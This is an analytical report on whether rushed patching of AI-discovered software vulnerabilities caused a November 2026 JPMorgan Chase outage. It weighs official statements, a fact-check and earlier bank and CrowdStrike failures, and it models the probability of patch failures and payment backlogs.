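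According to IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026), Warner saw no indication of "a cyberattack, foreign interference, or some coordinated effort". He argued that AI was exposing vulnerabilities so quickly that companies and agencies felt pressed to patch them, "often all at once". Gatz quotes him more fully as saying this put "tremendous strain" on systems not built for that pace. Warner linked this general problem to the week's outages by saying that "the evidence so far points toward legitimate efforts to secure our systems".

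Warner also said, "we still need to get to the bottom of these incidents". IANS noted that he did not identify the affected systems, give technical findings or establish a common cause. His statement therefore supports the idea that patching caused some of the outages, but he did not say it caused the one at Chase.

Warner's office went further the next day. Forlini reported that a spokesperson had linked the botched implementation of patches to the NSA failure and to the "banking outages". Forlini's next sentence lists Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase as banks that had outages that week. The list is Forlini's, though a reader could easily conclude that Warner's office had named JPMorgan Chase.

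The spokesperson probably had Chase in mind, because it was the only large US bank known to have had a major failure that week. The statement is the closest that an identified office came to blaming the Chase outage on a patch. But it referred to "outages", and someone with a technical account of Monday's events would more likely have described one outage that delayed payments at other banks, so the spokesperson may have been relying on the same early headlines as everyone else.

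The accounts also differ on how patching caused the outage. Warner and the congressional official described too many patches arriving too quickly, but a single botched patch can bring down a system.

### Whether Warner's account is independent

Warner's statement was on his website by 5:35 p.m. Eastern time on 17 November, about two hours before Stein's article appeared, so he was not repeating the article. It is harder to tell whether his spokesperson's comment drew on the article, because Fortune published the comment the following afternoon, when the article was widely known.

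Both men's information may still come from the same briefing. Stein reported that the NSA had briefed members of Congress, and Warner was an obvious person to brief because he helped to lead the Senate committee that oversees the agency. Warner and the congressional official also both used the phrase "all at once" and went on to say that the systems were not made for it. The official might have heard the same briefing as Warner, or worked with people who had. But the similar wording is weak evidence, because staff who spend a week discussing one subject tend to pick up each other's phrases.

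Warner could also have had his own information from banks, regulators or technology companies. In the calculation above, a fully independent account would raise the reader's estimate from 80% to 94%, while a second version of the same briefing would leave it at 80%. Warner's account should put the estimate between those figures, probably nearer 80%.

His account is probably also better on the NSA than on the banks, because the NSA answers to his committee and banks have no similar duty to explain a software fault to it.

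Like the executives, Warner had a reason to find the explanation attractive. Thompson (2026) reported in *Warner on recent tech outages* that by 19 November Warner was calling for federal regulation in response to the surge in vulnerabilities. The same day, Walsh (2026) reported in *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are* that the senator wanted a law requiring companies to disclose AI vulnerabilities. He had warned about AI and security for years before the outages, which made him more inclined than most to blame AI for them.

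### What administration officials said in public

Three senior Trump administration officials discussed the outages on the record that week. They may all have relied on the same government briefings, so their agreement that there was no attack is weaker evidence than the same finding from three separate investigations.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told CNBC on 17 November, "This is not a cyberattack." ABC News quoted him calling the failures "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes" at a House Homeland Security Committee hearing the next day. Officials at that hearing saw no sign of coordinated attacks, according to CBS News' *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say* (2026).

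Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, spoke to reporters in Manila, where he was travelling with the president. Gatz reported that he said there was "zero evidence" that the incidents were related. Associated Press' *Rubio says there's 'zero' information that U.S. outages are caused by a* (2026) gives a different claim in its headline, that there was "zero" information pointing to a hostile culprit. Rubio seems to have made both claims, because ABC News also quoted him as calling the outages "distinct" and "different in their causation". According to Reuters, he added that companies' patches were at times "creating short-term disruption in the way the system works".

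Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, gave CNBC a different explanation. He said organisations were putting new technology "on top of really old computer systems" and "it just seems to ...". He said he was 98% confident that there had been no cyberattack.

The table sets their quoted remarks beside the briefing report and Warner's statement.

| | Security patches | Overloaded systems | Connection between the outages |
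|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing report | Caused the outages | Yes | All came from fixes for flaws found by AI |
| Warner | Where "the evidence so far" points | Yes, as a general risk | No "coordinated effort" |
| Clayton | Only "maintenance and technical changes" | Not in the quoted remarks | None found so far |
| Rubio | Sometimes cause short disruptions | Not in the quoted remarks | None, each with its own cause |
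| Mullin | Only "new technology" | Yes | A pattern he expected to continue |

Clayton and Rubio appear to contradict the briefing report when they say that the outages were unrelated, but whether they do depends on what "related" means. The outages could have had different technical faults and still both have resulted from patches made in response to the same news. Officials trying to calm fears of an attack would naturally stress that the faults were separate. Rubio also talked about disruptive patches on the same trip, so he evidently saw no conflict between the two statements.

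Clayton's phrase "technical changes" could cover a security patch, a routine update, new equipment or a changed setting. If he meant it to apply to Chase, it would be useful evidence, because the bank never disclosed whether anyone had changed the failing system just before the outage.

He may not have meant it that precisely. The organisations behind four other failures had each described some kind of change or maintenance. The FAA blamed a new router, and Microsoft blamed an old server bug that routine network changes had exposed. The NSA cited scheduled maintenance, and Apple cited an internal update. JPMorgan Chase had mentioned only a bug. When summing up all five in one sentence, he could have extended the description to Chase without knowing whether it applied.

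Mullin's remark gives the least support to the idea of a failed patch, because people do not usually call a patch to existing software "new technology". His words fit the FAA failure better, since a contractor had installed a modern router on an ageing telecommunications network. He agreed with Stein's sources that old systems were being overwhelmed, but he mentioned neither AI nor vulnerabilities in his quoted explanation.

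### The Crosscheck objection

Within a day of the briefing report, the fact-checking site Crosscheck published *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026), which rated the report's main claim "Misleading". It rated as "Unproven" two ideas it thought the report implied: that rapid patching of old systems was a new and systemic risk, and that officials had been more candid in private than in public. It argued mainly that the official explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan Chase and the NSA "contradict that account".

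JPMorgan Chase's account of a bug doesn't contradict the report of the briefings, since the bug could have been in a rushed patch. The bank would have contradicted the report if it had said that nobody had changed the system recently or that the bug was years old.

The NSA's explanation is harder to reconcile with the reported briefings, because "scheduled routine maintenance" doesn't sound like a rush to close urgent vulnerabilities. Organisations often install patches during scheduled maintenance, so the agency could have been patching when its network failed. It may have added urgent patches to maintenance it had already planned, or one of the two descriptions may be inaccurate.

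Crosscheck's case is strongest on the FAA outage, which the agency blamed on a router that a contractor had installed while replacing copper lines with fibre. That work had no obvious connection to flaws found by AI, so Stein's claim about "widespread tech outages" was too broad if it covered the FAA's. It may not have, because the article came out on a Tuesday and referred to "this week's" outages, while the FAA failure was on the previous Friday. Bank executives and the NSA were also in no special position to know why an air traffic network had failed.

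The "Misleading" rating has another problem. Crosscheck was judging whether executives and the NSA had told Congress what they reportedly said, as well as whether it was true. JPMorgan Chase's public statement about a software bug cannot show that a private conversation never took place, or that the people in it said something else. Crosscheck had better reason to stress that all three sources were anonymous.

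### Statements after the article

The strongest later support came on 24 November from Brian Moynihan, the chief executive of Bank of America. Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*, reported for Fox Business that Moynihan blamed recent banking glitches on "real-time AI cybersecurity patching". Stein had attributed the same explanation to unnamed bank executives a week earlier, so Moynihan's on-the-record statement makes Stein's account of what executives were telling Congress considerably more believable.

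Moynihan's remarks provide less evidence about Chase. He may have been one of the executives in Stein's article, in which case his public remarks come from the same source, now named. He also runs a competitor, Bank of America. He would know what patching had done to its systems, and it had a very large patching effort under way, but he would not normally see JPMorgan's records. The Fox Business summary mentions banking glitches in general but not Chase.

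Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, had blamed "a deluge of patches" for "some of the recent outages" in a post on X that Forlini quoted. Arora deals with many large companies and could have heard about failed patches from customers. But "some" may not include the Chase outage, and his company sells security products, so it benefits when patching looks hard to manage.

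Outside experts who called the explanation plausible had not seen the bank's systems and were mostly reasoning from how such systems behave. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, was less satisfied. He told ABC News, in its article of 24 November, that "no one has fully explained anything" beyond saying that patches had caused outages.

The coverage up to that date contains no denial from JPMorgan Chase or the NSA of the briefing report, and no correction from The Washington Sun. JPMorgan Chase's silence is again only weak evidence, because large banks seldom comment on private conversations with members of Congress, and Stein had not publicly accused the bank of anything specific that it needed to deny.

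## Checking whether a security fix could cause this kind of failure

A security fix could have caused an outage like the one at Chase. Security work has brought down large services before, and other software changes have disrupted banks' payments for days. But an old bug, a burst of traffic or a failing machine can produce the same symptoms, so the fact that a patch can stop payments does not prove that one did on 16 November.

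### How a patch can stop payments

The patch may contain a new bug. Suppose a programmer closes a vulnerability by making a payment program reject messages over a certain length, but sets the limit too low. The program then blocks the attack but also rejects some genuine payments.

Any software change can cause this kind of failure, as one did at Lloyds Banking Group in March 2026. Lloyds told a parliamentary committee that an overnight IT change had introduced a software defect, Computer Weekly reported, so it would have been accurate to attribute the failure to either a bug or a change. If two customers asked to see their transactions within a fraction of a second of each other, one might see the other's. *Nearly half a million customers hit by Lloyds IT glitch* (Kalia, 2026) reported that the bank exposed the data of up to 447,936 customers. A test with a handful of users would probably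 have missed the defect, because it appeared only when requests almost coincided.

A patch with no bug of its own can expose an old one in another program. The best-documented example comes from Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic. On 5 December 2025 its engineers were shielding customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. As Cloudflare (2025) explained the same day, the outage developed in four steps:

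1. The engineers began to increase the amount of each web request that the company's firewall could inspect. They released this change gradually.
2. They noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they switched the tool off. They used a different system for this, which sent the change to every server within seconds.
3. On older servers, switching off the tool caused the software to run a faulty piece of code that nobody had noticed for many years.
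4. Websites behind those servers returned errors for about 25 minutes, until the engineers reversed the change. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

Both accounts of the Chase outage would have been true of this Cloudflare outage, because it involved a software bug and no attack, and security work had triggered the bug. The main fix wasn't the part that failed, so anyone who checked only that fix would have missed the trigger. Cloudflare added that a longer outage on 18 November 2025 had also followed a change meant to help with a security problem.

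Banks have had similar trouble on a smaller scale. In a letter to the British parliament's Treasury Committee, Barclays (2025) listed 33 incidents between January 2023 and January 2025. In one, a network change exposed a fault in unrelated database software and interrupted Faster Payments, a British system for near-instant transfers. In August 2024 a change to security settings disrupted online banking for five hours, and a month later a change made to meet security requirements affected three payment systems. However, the list does not mention any patch that closed a vulnerability.

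Two patches that each work alone can also fail when installed together. For example, one patch might make a bank's app send payments in a safer new format, while another makes the ledger reject any format it doesn't recognise. Engineers test each patch against the old version of the other program, and both pass. If the bank then installs both, the ledger rejects every payment from the app.

Testing every combination is impractical because 170 patches make 14,365 pairs, and 1,400 make almost a million. Most pairs involve programs that never interact, but somebody has to know which programs do. Amit Shah, who runs the software company InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that the person approving a patch sees "a recommendation, not the systems it touches".

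Other patches only slow a system down. Suppose each payment takes ten milliseconds of a machine's time, and a patch adds a security check that takes three more. A machine that was busy 80% of the time now gets 4% more work than it can handle, so a queue forms. If the machine is that busy only around midday, a patch installed overnight could seem harmless all morning.

Restarts can have the same effect, because the machines still running have to carry the whole load. Barclays recorded an incident in June 2024 in which a supplier's planned maintenance overran and Faster Payments ran at half capacity, which delayed payments.

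Finally, a rollback can fail if the old version of a program cannot work with the data or other programs that the new version left behind. At Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) in 2012, a failed rollback extended a one-night problem into weeks of disruption.

Careful companies install a change on a few machines first, which makes a large outage by any of these routes less likely. But some systems are hard to divide that way. A bank may have many web servers but only one master ledger, and the Chase outage probably began in an internal system that many services shared. A company can also release its main fix gradually and still send a related change everywhere at once, as Cloudflare did.

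### Two senses of "overwhelm"

The fixes that reportedly overwhelmed the systems may have overloaded the machines or outpaced the staff who test patches.

People who work in security mostly describe a lack of time for testing. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, told Forlini that "we don't always have time to fully test every update". Attackers can also study a published vulnerability, so a bank that spends longer testing a fix stays exposed for longer. Yuval Itzchakov, who co-founded a security company, told Reuters that emergency patches reach core systems within hours, "often without the full testing cycle". He added that these patches change components that everything else depends on. Both men were describing the industry in general, not the failure at Chase.

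The chance of a serious failure grows with the number of patches installed. If each patch has a 0.1% chance of causing one, independently of the others, the chance that 170 patches all go in safely is 0.999^170, or about 84%. That leaves about a 16% chance of at least one serious failure. With 1,400 patches, that chance rises to about 75%.

All of these inputs are assumptions, including the numbers of patches, and the result is very sensitive to the failure rate:

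| Assumed chance of failure per patch | At least one failure in 170 patches | At least one failure in 1,400 patches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.7% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 16% | 75% |
| 1% | 82% | Over 99.9% |

The assumption that patches fail independently is also doubtful. If several patches share a flaw because they come from the same supplier, failures will cluster, and the chance of at least one will be lower than the figure in the table. But a team that has to install 1,400 patches in the time it normally takes to install 170 will probably make more mistakes with each one, which would raise that chance.

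The 75% figure is the chance that at least one patch goes badly wrong at a bank that installs 1,400 of them, not the chance that a patch caused the Chase outage. If twenty large banks each installed that many in the same week, about fifteen should have had a serious failure. Forlini named three large US banks with outages in the week of the Chase failure, and one, Bank of America, said its systems were operating normally. So either patches fail less often than assumed in the calculation, or banks installed fewer of them, or banks caught most failures before customers noticed.

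For example, if overloaded machines can instead process only 600 of the 1,000 payments arriving each minute, the queue grows by 400 a minute and reaches 96,000 after four hours. If engineers then restore capacity to 1,200 a minute, the system can clear only 200 queued payments a minute because new ones keep arriving. Emptying the queue takes another eight hours, so the four-hour fault disrupts payments for twelve hours in total.

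No single payment waits that long. If the system handles payments in the order they arrive, a payment sent at the moment of the repair has 96,000 ahead of it and goes through 80 minutes later.

The disruption at Chase probably lasted about eight hours in all. On the same assumed figures, a four-hour fault would be consistent with that total if only 800 payments a minute arrived after the repair, which is plausible for an evening. But the queue would be just as long if a failing disk had slowed the machines, so a slow recovery doesn't favor a patch over other causes.

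The bank's own explanation fits the testing problem better than it fits the overload, because an untested patch may contain or expose a bug. A patch that works as intended but needs more computing power is a bug only in a loose sense.

### Four earlier failures

After four well-documented failures, the public waited between 18 days and more than four and a half years for a detailed explanation. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), investigated RBS and TSB, another British bank. The table's details of those cases come from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2014) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2022), and its details of the other two come from CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) and the letter from Barclays. Microsoft's estimate of the number of computers comes from TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, and the shares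 of Barclays customers come from a later letter by the chief executive of Barclays UK, Maru (2025).

| Failure | Recent change | Cause identified | Time until that explanation | Numbers affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBS, June 2012 | Upgrade to batch-scheduling software, then a rollback | The two versions were incompatible | 2 years 5 months | At least 6.5 million customers |
| TSB, April 2018 | Move to a new banking platform | Configuration errors, after poor planning and incomplete testing | 4 years 8 months | An unstated share of about 5.2 million customers |
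| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Update to a security product's detection rules | The rules did not match the program that read them | 18 days | About 8.5 million Windows computers |
| Barclays, January 2025 | None named | A software problem in the mainframe's operating system | 26 days | 12% of retail and business customers and 45% of corporate clients |

The published findings do not describe any of the three changes in the table as an attempt to fix a vulnerability, so these cases are better evidence about software changes in general than about security patches.

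The trouble at RBS began with the batch scheduler, the program that puts a bank's overnight updates in the right order. On Sunday 17 June 2012, RBS engineers upgraded the scheduler for NatWest and Ulster Bank, which RBS owned, because the old version was losing technical support. On Monday evening, the mainframe, the large central computer that ran the updates, was under unusually heavy load. The system slowed down and several batches failed. Staff completed that night's work by entering commands by hand.

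On Tuesday they rolled the software back. They had tested a return from Version 2 to Version 1, but had installed Version 2A, which included an extra patch and was incompatible with Version 1. Many jobs failed to appear in the queues, and unprocessed work piled up. On Wednesday customers could not use some online services or get accurate balances from cash machines.

The queue calculation above assumes that a backlog does not slow the machines down, but at Ulster Bank it did. The bank fell more than a day behind, so each day's processing started before the previous day's had finished, and the two interfered with each other. Most of RBS's and NatWest's systems were working again by 26 June, but most of Ulster Bank's were not until 10 July.

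As in the Chase outage, customers of other banks also suffered, because payments from RBS's customers did not reach them. RBS later paid £460,000 to people and firms that were not its customers, and about £70.3 million to its UK customers.

RBS's customers noticed a problem on the morning three days after the upgrade. If JPMorgan Chase changed a system over the weekend of 14 and 15 November, that change could plausibly have caused trouble at midday on Monday. An old bug triggered by Monday's traffic could also have caused it, even if the bank had changed nothing.

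Even the regulators described the cause of the RBS failure differently. The Central Bank of Ireland, which dealt with Ulster Bank's business in the Republic, traced the immediate cause to difficulties with the upgrade. The FCA blamed the incompatibility that emerged when staff removed the upgrade.

TSB is a weaker parallel, since moving a whole bank to a new platform is a far bigger job than installing a patch, but it is more useful as evidence about testing. The new platform had two data centres that shared the work, but engineers tested its performance under heavy use in only one of them. After the move, errors in how the two centres worked together cut off customers who were using the app and website. By then the bank could not realistically return to the old platform. It did not return to normal until December 2018, and it paid £32.7 million in redress, according to the Bank of England.

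CrowdStrike sells software that watches computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent its customers new detection rules that relied on 21 pieces of information, but the program that read the rules received only 20. When the program looked for the twenty-first, it accessed memory it should not have read, and Windows crashed.

The mismatch had existed since February. Nobody had noticed because the earlier rules and the company's test rules accepted any value in the twenty-first position, so the program never had to read it. The crash required both the February release and the July update. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, based on the times in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, but it had not released the rules in stages, and the computers had already crashed.

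CrowdStrike's early account, *Technical Details on Today's Outage*, identified the file involved, blamed a "logic flaw" and promised to find out how the flaw had arisen. CrowdStrike could hardly have kept quiet about an update that all its customers had received, whereas a change inside JPMorgan Chase might be known only to the bank and a supplier.

TSB and CrowdStrike both ran tests that differed from real use, though neither was dealing with a flood of vulnerabilities found by AI. A team with plenty of time can make the same mistake. Google drew the same lesson from a failure of its Calendar service, where engineers' extensive testing did not follow the path of real use. So if a patch did bring down Chase's systems, that would not show that the bank had rushed the patch, which is what the briefing report alleged.

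Of the four, the Barclays outage looks most like the one at Chase. It began on Friday 31 January 2025, when the bank's mainframe slowed progressively through the day. Only 5% of login attempts failed, but 56% of the customers who tried to make a payment after logging in could not. The fault also affected the technology in branches and call centres. Unlike at Chase, cards and cash machines mostly kept working.

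Within two hours of the outage starting, Barclays gave the press a statement on the status of its services. In a letter to the Treasury Committee 26 days after the outage, it blamed a software problem in "a critical module" of the mainframe's operating system and ruled out a cyberattack. The mainframe's supplier had sent a software fix five days earlier, so the bug was probably in the supplier's code.

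Barclays' letter did not say what triggered the bug, even though Members of Parliament had asked directly what caused the failure and the bank had taken nearly four weeks to answer. JPMorgan Chase's statements also left out the trigger. One could construct a plausible account from the routes above in which a failed patch caused the Barclays failure, and the letter would neither support nor contradict it. The reported briefings give more reason to suspect a patch at Chase, but the fact that a patch could cause such a failure is no more proof at Chase than at Barclays.

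### Outages with no recent change

Some bugs surface without any recent change. In April 2024, Barclays customers got errors for twelve hours when they tried to move money into a type of tax-free savings account through the app. The bank blamed a defect in how its software handled the end of the tax year. By that account, the date triggered the failure, but the entry is only a sentence long and doesn't rule out a recent edit to the code for the new tax year.

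TSB's chief executive, Marc Armengol, told the Treasury Committee what had caused nine incidents (Payment Expert, 2025). Three came from hardware, three came from a lack of capacity, two followed changes by a supplier, and one came from a slow database. Seven therefore had no stated link to a change, but some could still have had one, because an upgrade can use up a machine's spare capacity, as happened on the first night at RBS.

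A date error, a hardware failure, or a surge in traffic that exposed an old bug would all fit the little that JPMorgan Chase has disclosed.

### How often outages follow changes

The most detailed public figures on what triggers outages come from Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which covers a sample of thousands of the company's internal outage reports from 2010 to 2017. New versions of programs triggered 37% of the outages, new configurations triggered 31%, and hardware triggered 2%.

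Google recorded root causes separately from triggers, and software was the most common root cause, at about 41%. An outage could therefore have a software fault as its root cause and a change as its trigger.

These figures are of limited use for judging a bank in 2026 because they are old and come only from Google, which changes its software far more often than most banks do. The percentages for the eight listed triggers also add up to 100, so they may leave out outages with rarer triggers.

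British banks have published more relevant but rougher figures. Barclays attributed 12 of its 33 incidents, or 36%, to changes in technology, 10 to operational error and 7 to third parties, which leaves 4 unexplained. The true share for changes may be higher, since a supplier's failure can begin with a change at the supplier. At TSB, changes caused two in nine incidents. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, counted 158 failures over two years in major banks' replies to the Treasury Committee. The two most common causes were third-party problems and planned changes.

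Each bank categorised its own incidents, and nobody checked that the banks used the same categories. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centre failures, warned in its 2026 analysis that tracking outages is "neither simple nor consistent", partly because some outages remain confidential.

The figures suggest that the chance that a recent change of some kind caused a large outage is perhaps a third to two thirds, before anyone looks at the details. Security work accounts for a much smaller share. Of the 33 Barclays incidents, 2 (6%) involved changes to security settings, and one more involved new security devices. Anyone who starts with even odds that a security patch caused the Chase outage is therefore assuming that banks were patching far more in November 2026 than Barclays was in 2023 and 2024, or much less carefully.

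## Checking how much patching banks were doing

Banks had far more vulnerabilities to fix in November 2026 than a year earlier, and JPMorgan Chase had been warning about the workload since April. A failed patch was therefore a more likely cause of an outage than it would have been in 2025. But the amount of patching does not show that a patch caused this outage, which could also have come from an old bug, heavy Monday traffic or a hardware failure.

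### What AI models found

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. *Patchmageddon* (Cembalest, 2026), a paper for J.P. Morgan's investment clients, collected the early results. While testing Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model. In the first month, Anthropic and the organisations testing Mythos found over 10,000 serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities.

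Cembalest also interviewed Pat Opet, JPMorgan Chase's global chief information security officer, in the private bank's July webcast, *The Year of the Trojan Fire Horse*. Opet said security researchers had missed some of the flaws for decades, even in heavily studied software such as the Linux operating system.

Many bank systems still run programs written decades ago in languages such as COBOL, which few current programmers know well. The new models can read that code. They can also combine several minor flaws into one serious attack, so a bank can no longer safely leave all the minor ones for later.

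Finding a flaw is much quicker than fixing it. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's figures in *Patchmageddon*, the maintainers of open-source software (code that anyone may use, often maintained by volunteers) had received reports of 1,596 flaws and patched 97 of them, or about 6%. Some of the reports may have been false alarms. Still, most patches for the flaws found that spring did not yet exist in May, so banks would have had to install them over the following months.

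### Why a known flaw becomes urgent

Attackers can compare a program before and after a patch, find the lines that changed and work out what the change prevents. They can then attack anyone who has not installed the patch. Cembalest wrote that AI can now do this in minutes. In Anthropic's own tests, an early version of Mythos turned known vulnerabilities into working attacks in under a day, for less than $2,000 and without human help.

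Mythos was hard to get, but attackers did not need it. By July, JPMorgan's testers had found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model anyone can download, was about as good at such work as the best American models.

*Patchmageddon* also reported that the median time between the disclosure of a vulnerability and the first known attack on it had fallen from roughly a year in 2021 to one day in 2026. Both figures come from the Zero Day Clock, a dashboard run by the security chief of Sysdig, which sells cloud security. The median covers only the vulnerabilities that attackers exploit, which are 1.5% to 2% of those disclosed each year. The 2026 figure is probably too low, because it leaves out vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 that attackers will first exploit in 2027.

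Banks therefore do not have to install every patch within a day. But a bank cannot be sure in advance which 2% of flaws attackers will exploit, so it has to treat many more than 2% as urgent.

### Which banks had Mythos

JPMorgan Chase had access to Mythos. Cembalest compared the costs of Kimi K3 and Mythos on the same set of the bank's security tests, and said on the webcast that the bank was learning from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected organisations. At first only 12 large companies in that programme had Mythos, according to American Banker's *Mythos is 'very high risk'*. By July about 150 US organisations and government agencies had it.

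It is less clear whether other banks had Mythos. The White House urged JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley to look for flaws, according to *AI Models Uncover Software Bugs at Unprecedented Rates*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. That does not establish that all five had the model. Bank of America was fixing flaws that Mythos had found, but a bank can learn of such flaws from its software suppliers without running Mythos.

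### JPMorgan Chase's own patching

The bank's technology leaders published advice for other companies on 17 April in *Fortifying the enterprise* (JPMorganChase, 2026). It called patching processes designed for quarterly releases "a liability" and recommended emergency routes that let critical security patches skip non-essential approvals. On fixing critical flaws in systems exposed to the internet, it said, "When you set a new record, beat it." It also told companies to test patches before installing them, to minimise disruption and outages.

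Seven months before the Chase outage, the bank was recommending faster patching and knew that patches could cause outages. Its advice doesn't show how quickly it patched its own systems, or whether it ever used an emergency route. The bank also recommended patching internet-facing systems first, but the Chase fault was probably in an internal system. A rushed patch in April would more likely have gone to the website than to the account ledger, though by November the bank could have moved on to internal systems.

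In May, Jamie Dimon said at an Anthropic event that JPMorgan Chase could probably deal with the vulnerabilities in its own applications in "a year or so". If that estimate was right, the bank was about halfway through when the outage happened. His estimate is the best public evidence that the bank was still patching its own software in November.

In July, Opet told Cembalest that testing new software and putting it into live use was "a very careful process" for companies like JPMorgan Chase. He also said that updating all of the bank's open-source components to the latest versions would remove half of their serious flaws.

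Such an upgrade can be riskier than a small patch because a new version usually contains many changes besides the security fix. *Patchmageddon* noted that it may also require further work on databases and related programs. If one failed, a bank could reasonably call it routine maintenance, and a critic could reasonably call it a security fix.

*Patchmageddon* is weaker evidence about the bank than its origin suggests. Cembalest thanked Opet and seven other colleagues for substantial contributions, but he is an investment strategist, the views are formally his own, and most of the figures come from outside companies. One figure, that over 80% of security professionals had held back patches to avoid disrupting work, comes from a 2019 study by Tanium, which sells software for installing patches. The paper's warning of a "tsunami of patches" was a forecast for companies in general.

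None of these statements include how many people JPMorgan Chase had assigned to patching or how much it was spending on it. Any estimate of how much more the bank was patching than a year earlier has to rely on figures about other companies.

### Dimon's remark about arsonists

Dimon compared paying AI companies for protection against AI threats to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists". Wisevoter's *JPMorgan's Dimon Likens AI Protection to Arsonist's Extinguisher* (2026) took the wording from a Financial Times article of 6 December, but Dimon had made the remark at an event in November. *纵火者来卖灭火器！银行业怒斥AI巨头* (董, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same article, cites people familiar with the matter for the remark and dates it to only days after the outage.

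In his reported remarks, Dimon complained about having to pay the companies whose technology had created the threat. Despite the timing, he did not say that work on flaws found by AI had brought down Chase, and he could have resented the payments whatever caused the outage. Executives at two other large banks told the newspaper that they shared his resentment.

His tone had changed since May, when he praised Anthropic for giving companies time to study Mythos and prepare. The outage might have contributed to the change, but so might six months of expenses. The $25 billion industry cost that both summaries mention is for replacing encryption in a hurry, not for patching.

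### What the figures count

Microsoft's monthly security updates show the growth most clearly. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches a Record 570 Security Flaws* (2026) gives the July figure and reports that Microsoft attributed the increase to discoveries made with AI.

| Month in 2026 | Flaws fixed by Microsoft | Same month in 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | At least 570 | Not given | Krebs on Security |
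| October | About 1,400 | About 170 | Stanciuc, citing The Wall Street Journal |
| November | More than 1,200 | A little over 60 | Reuters, citing the security company Qualys |

The November 2025 figure is inferred from Qualys's statement that the November 2026 total was "nearly 20 times higher" than a year before. The workload fell slightly between October and November 2026, even though October's total was only about eight times that of a year before. The ratio rose because Microsoft had fixed unusually few flaws in November 2025.

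The table counts flaws, not patches. Microsoft bundles most of its Windows fixes into one monthly update, so a bank does not install 1,400 separate patches on each machine. The illustrative 75% chance of a serious failure is based on 1,400 separate patches, so it does not apply to a single monthly update. The figures also exclude the mainframes on which large banks often keep their ledgers, because they do not run Windows.

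Microsoft releases its main batch of fixes on the second Tuesday of the month, which in November was the 10th. The weekend before the Chase outage was therefore the first after the release, and banks often install changes at weekends. This is only weak evidence that a failed patch caused the outage, because a weekend follows the release every month and October's batch was larger.

The broadest figure is the number of vulnerabilities publicly disclosed in any company's products. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, told Reuters that the total for 2026 had reached 100,000 by mid-November. *Patchmageddon* gives 48,185 for all of 2025. At the 2026 pace, the year would end with about 113,000, or 2.4 times the 2025 total.

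Attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of the 100,000 disclosed flaws, or about 1.4%. That is slightly below the usual 1.5% to 2%, so by this measure the large number of disclosures had not made the average flaw more likely to be exploited. The count will rise as investigators discover more attacks.

The total is a poor measure of a bank's workload. No bank uses every product on the list, so many of the 100,000 would not concern JPMorgan Chase. Public lists also do not normally include flaws in software that a bank wrote for itself, and those were the ones Dimon expected to spend a year fixing.

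Kobie (2026), in *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*, reported that the bank had added 1,000 temporary contractors to 3,000 of its own staff to fix flaws found by Mythos and other models. The bank announced this in October, but it had brought the contractors in between April and June, according to Faridi (2026), in *Bank Of America Engages Contractors To Address Software Weaknesses*. The work had therefore been under way for at least four months when the Chase outage happened.

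The one-third increase in staff does not mean the bank applied a third more patches, since the 3,000 staff may have taken on the work only that year. The bank's spending doesn't show how much patching it did either. Brian Moynihan, its chief executive, said it had spent hundreds of millions of dollars in a quarter, but that sum also covered work on its controls against money laundering.

### A failure of implementation or a necessary phase

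People who work with these systems disagree about whether patching has to be so disruptive. Amit Shah of InstaLILY AI told Forlini that the outages were "a failure of implementation", because AI can find a flaw in seconds without identifying what else the fix will break. Jeff Collins, who runs the IT company WanAware, said that testing and deployment safeguards "remain stuck at human speed". On this view, companies could avoid most of the outages if they knew how their systems depended on one another and could test changes faster.

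Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance rejected the word "failure". He expects the number of discoveries and patches to follow a "bell curve", peaking and then falling as companies fix the underlying problems. He compared the disruption to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which annoys drivers but is better than letting it collapse.

Both sides agree that there are more patches than companies can test properly, but they disagree about whether a well-run company could have kept up. If Shah and Collins are right, companies with good automated testing should already be having fewer outages than their competitors. If Steinhauer is right, even those companies will have trouble until the backlog shrinks. Nobody has published a comparison that would settle the disagreement.

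Shah and Collins both run technology companies, and a diagnosis of poor tools and slow processes suits a company that sells better ones. Others quoted on the outages also have products to sell. Qualys and VulnCheck help companies find and rank vulnerabilities, and Yuval Itzchakov's company tests customers' defences by attacking them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells the model that finds the flaws, took a view close to Steinhauer's in May. He called this "a moment of danger" with a better world beyond it, according to American Banker. Steinhauer works for a non-profit and has less obvious reason to favour his answer.

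Steinhauer's bridge analogy supports planned closures better than outages like Chase's, because a highways department usually gives notice, while Chase's customers had no warning before they found out at about noon on a Monday. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, had warned in September 2026 that routine patching schedules were too slow, and it cited guidance on accepting planned downtime. A bank following such guidance might close its app for two hours early on a Sunday, with notice, to install a patch and check it before customers return.

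### From heavy patching to one outage

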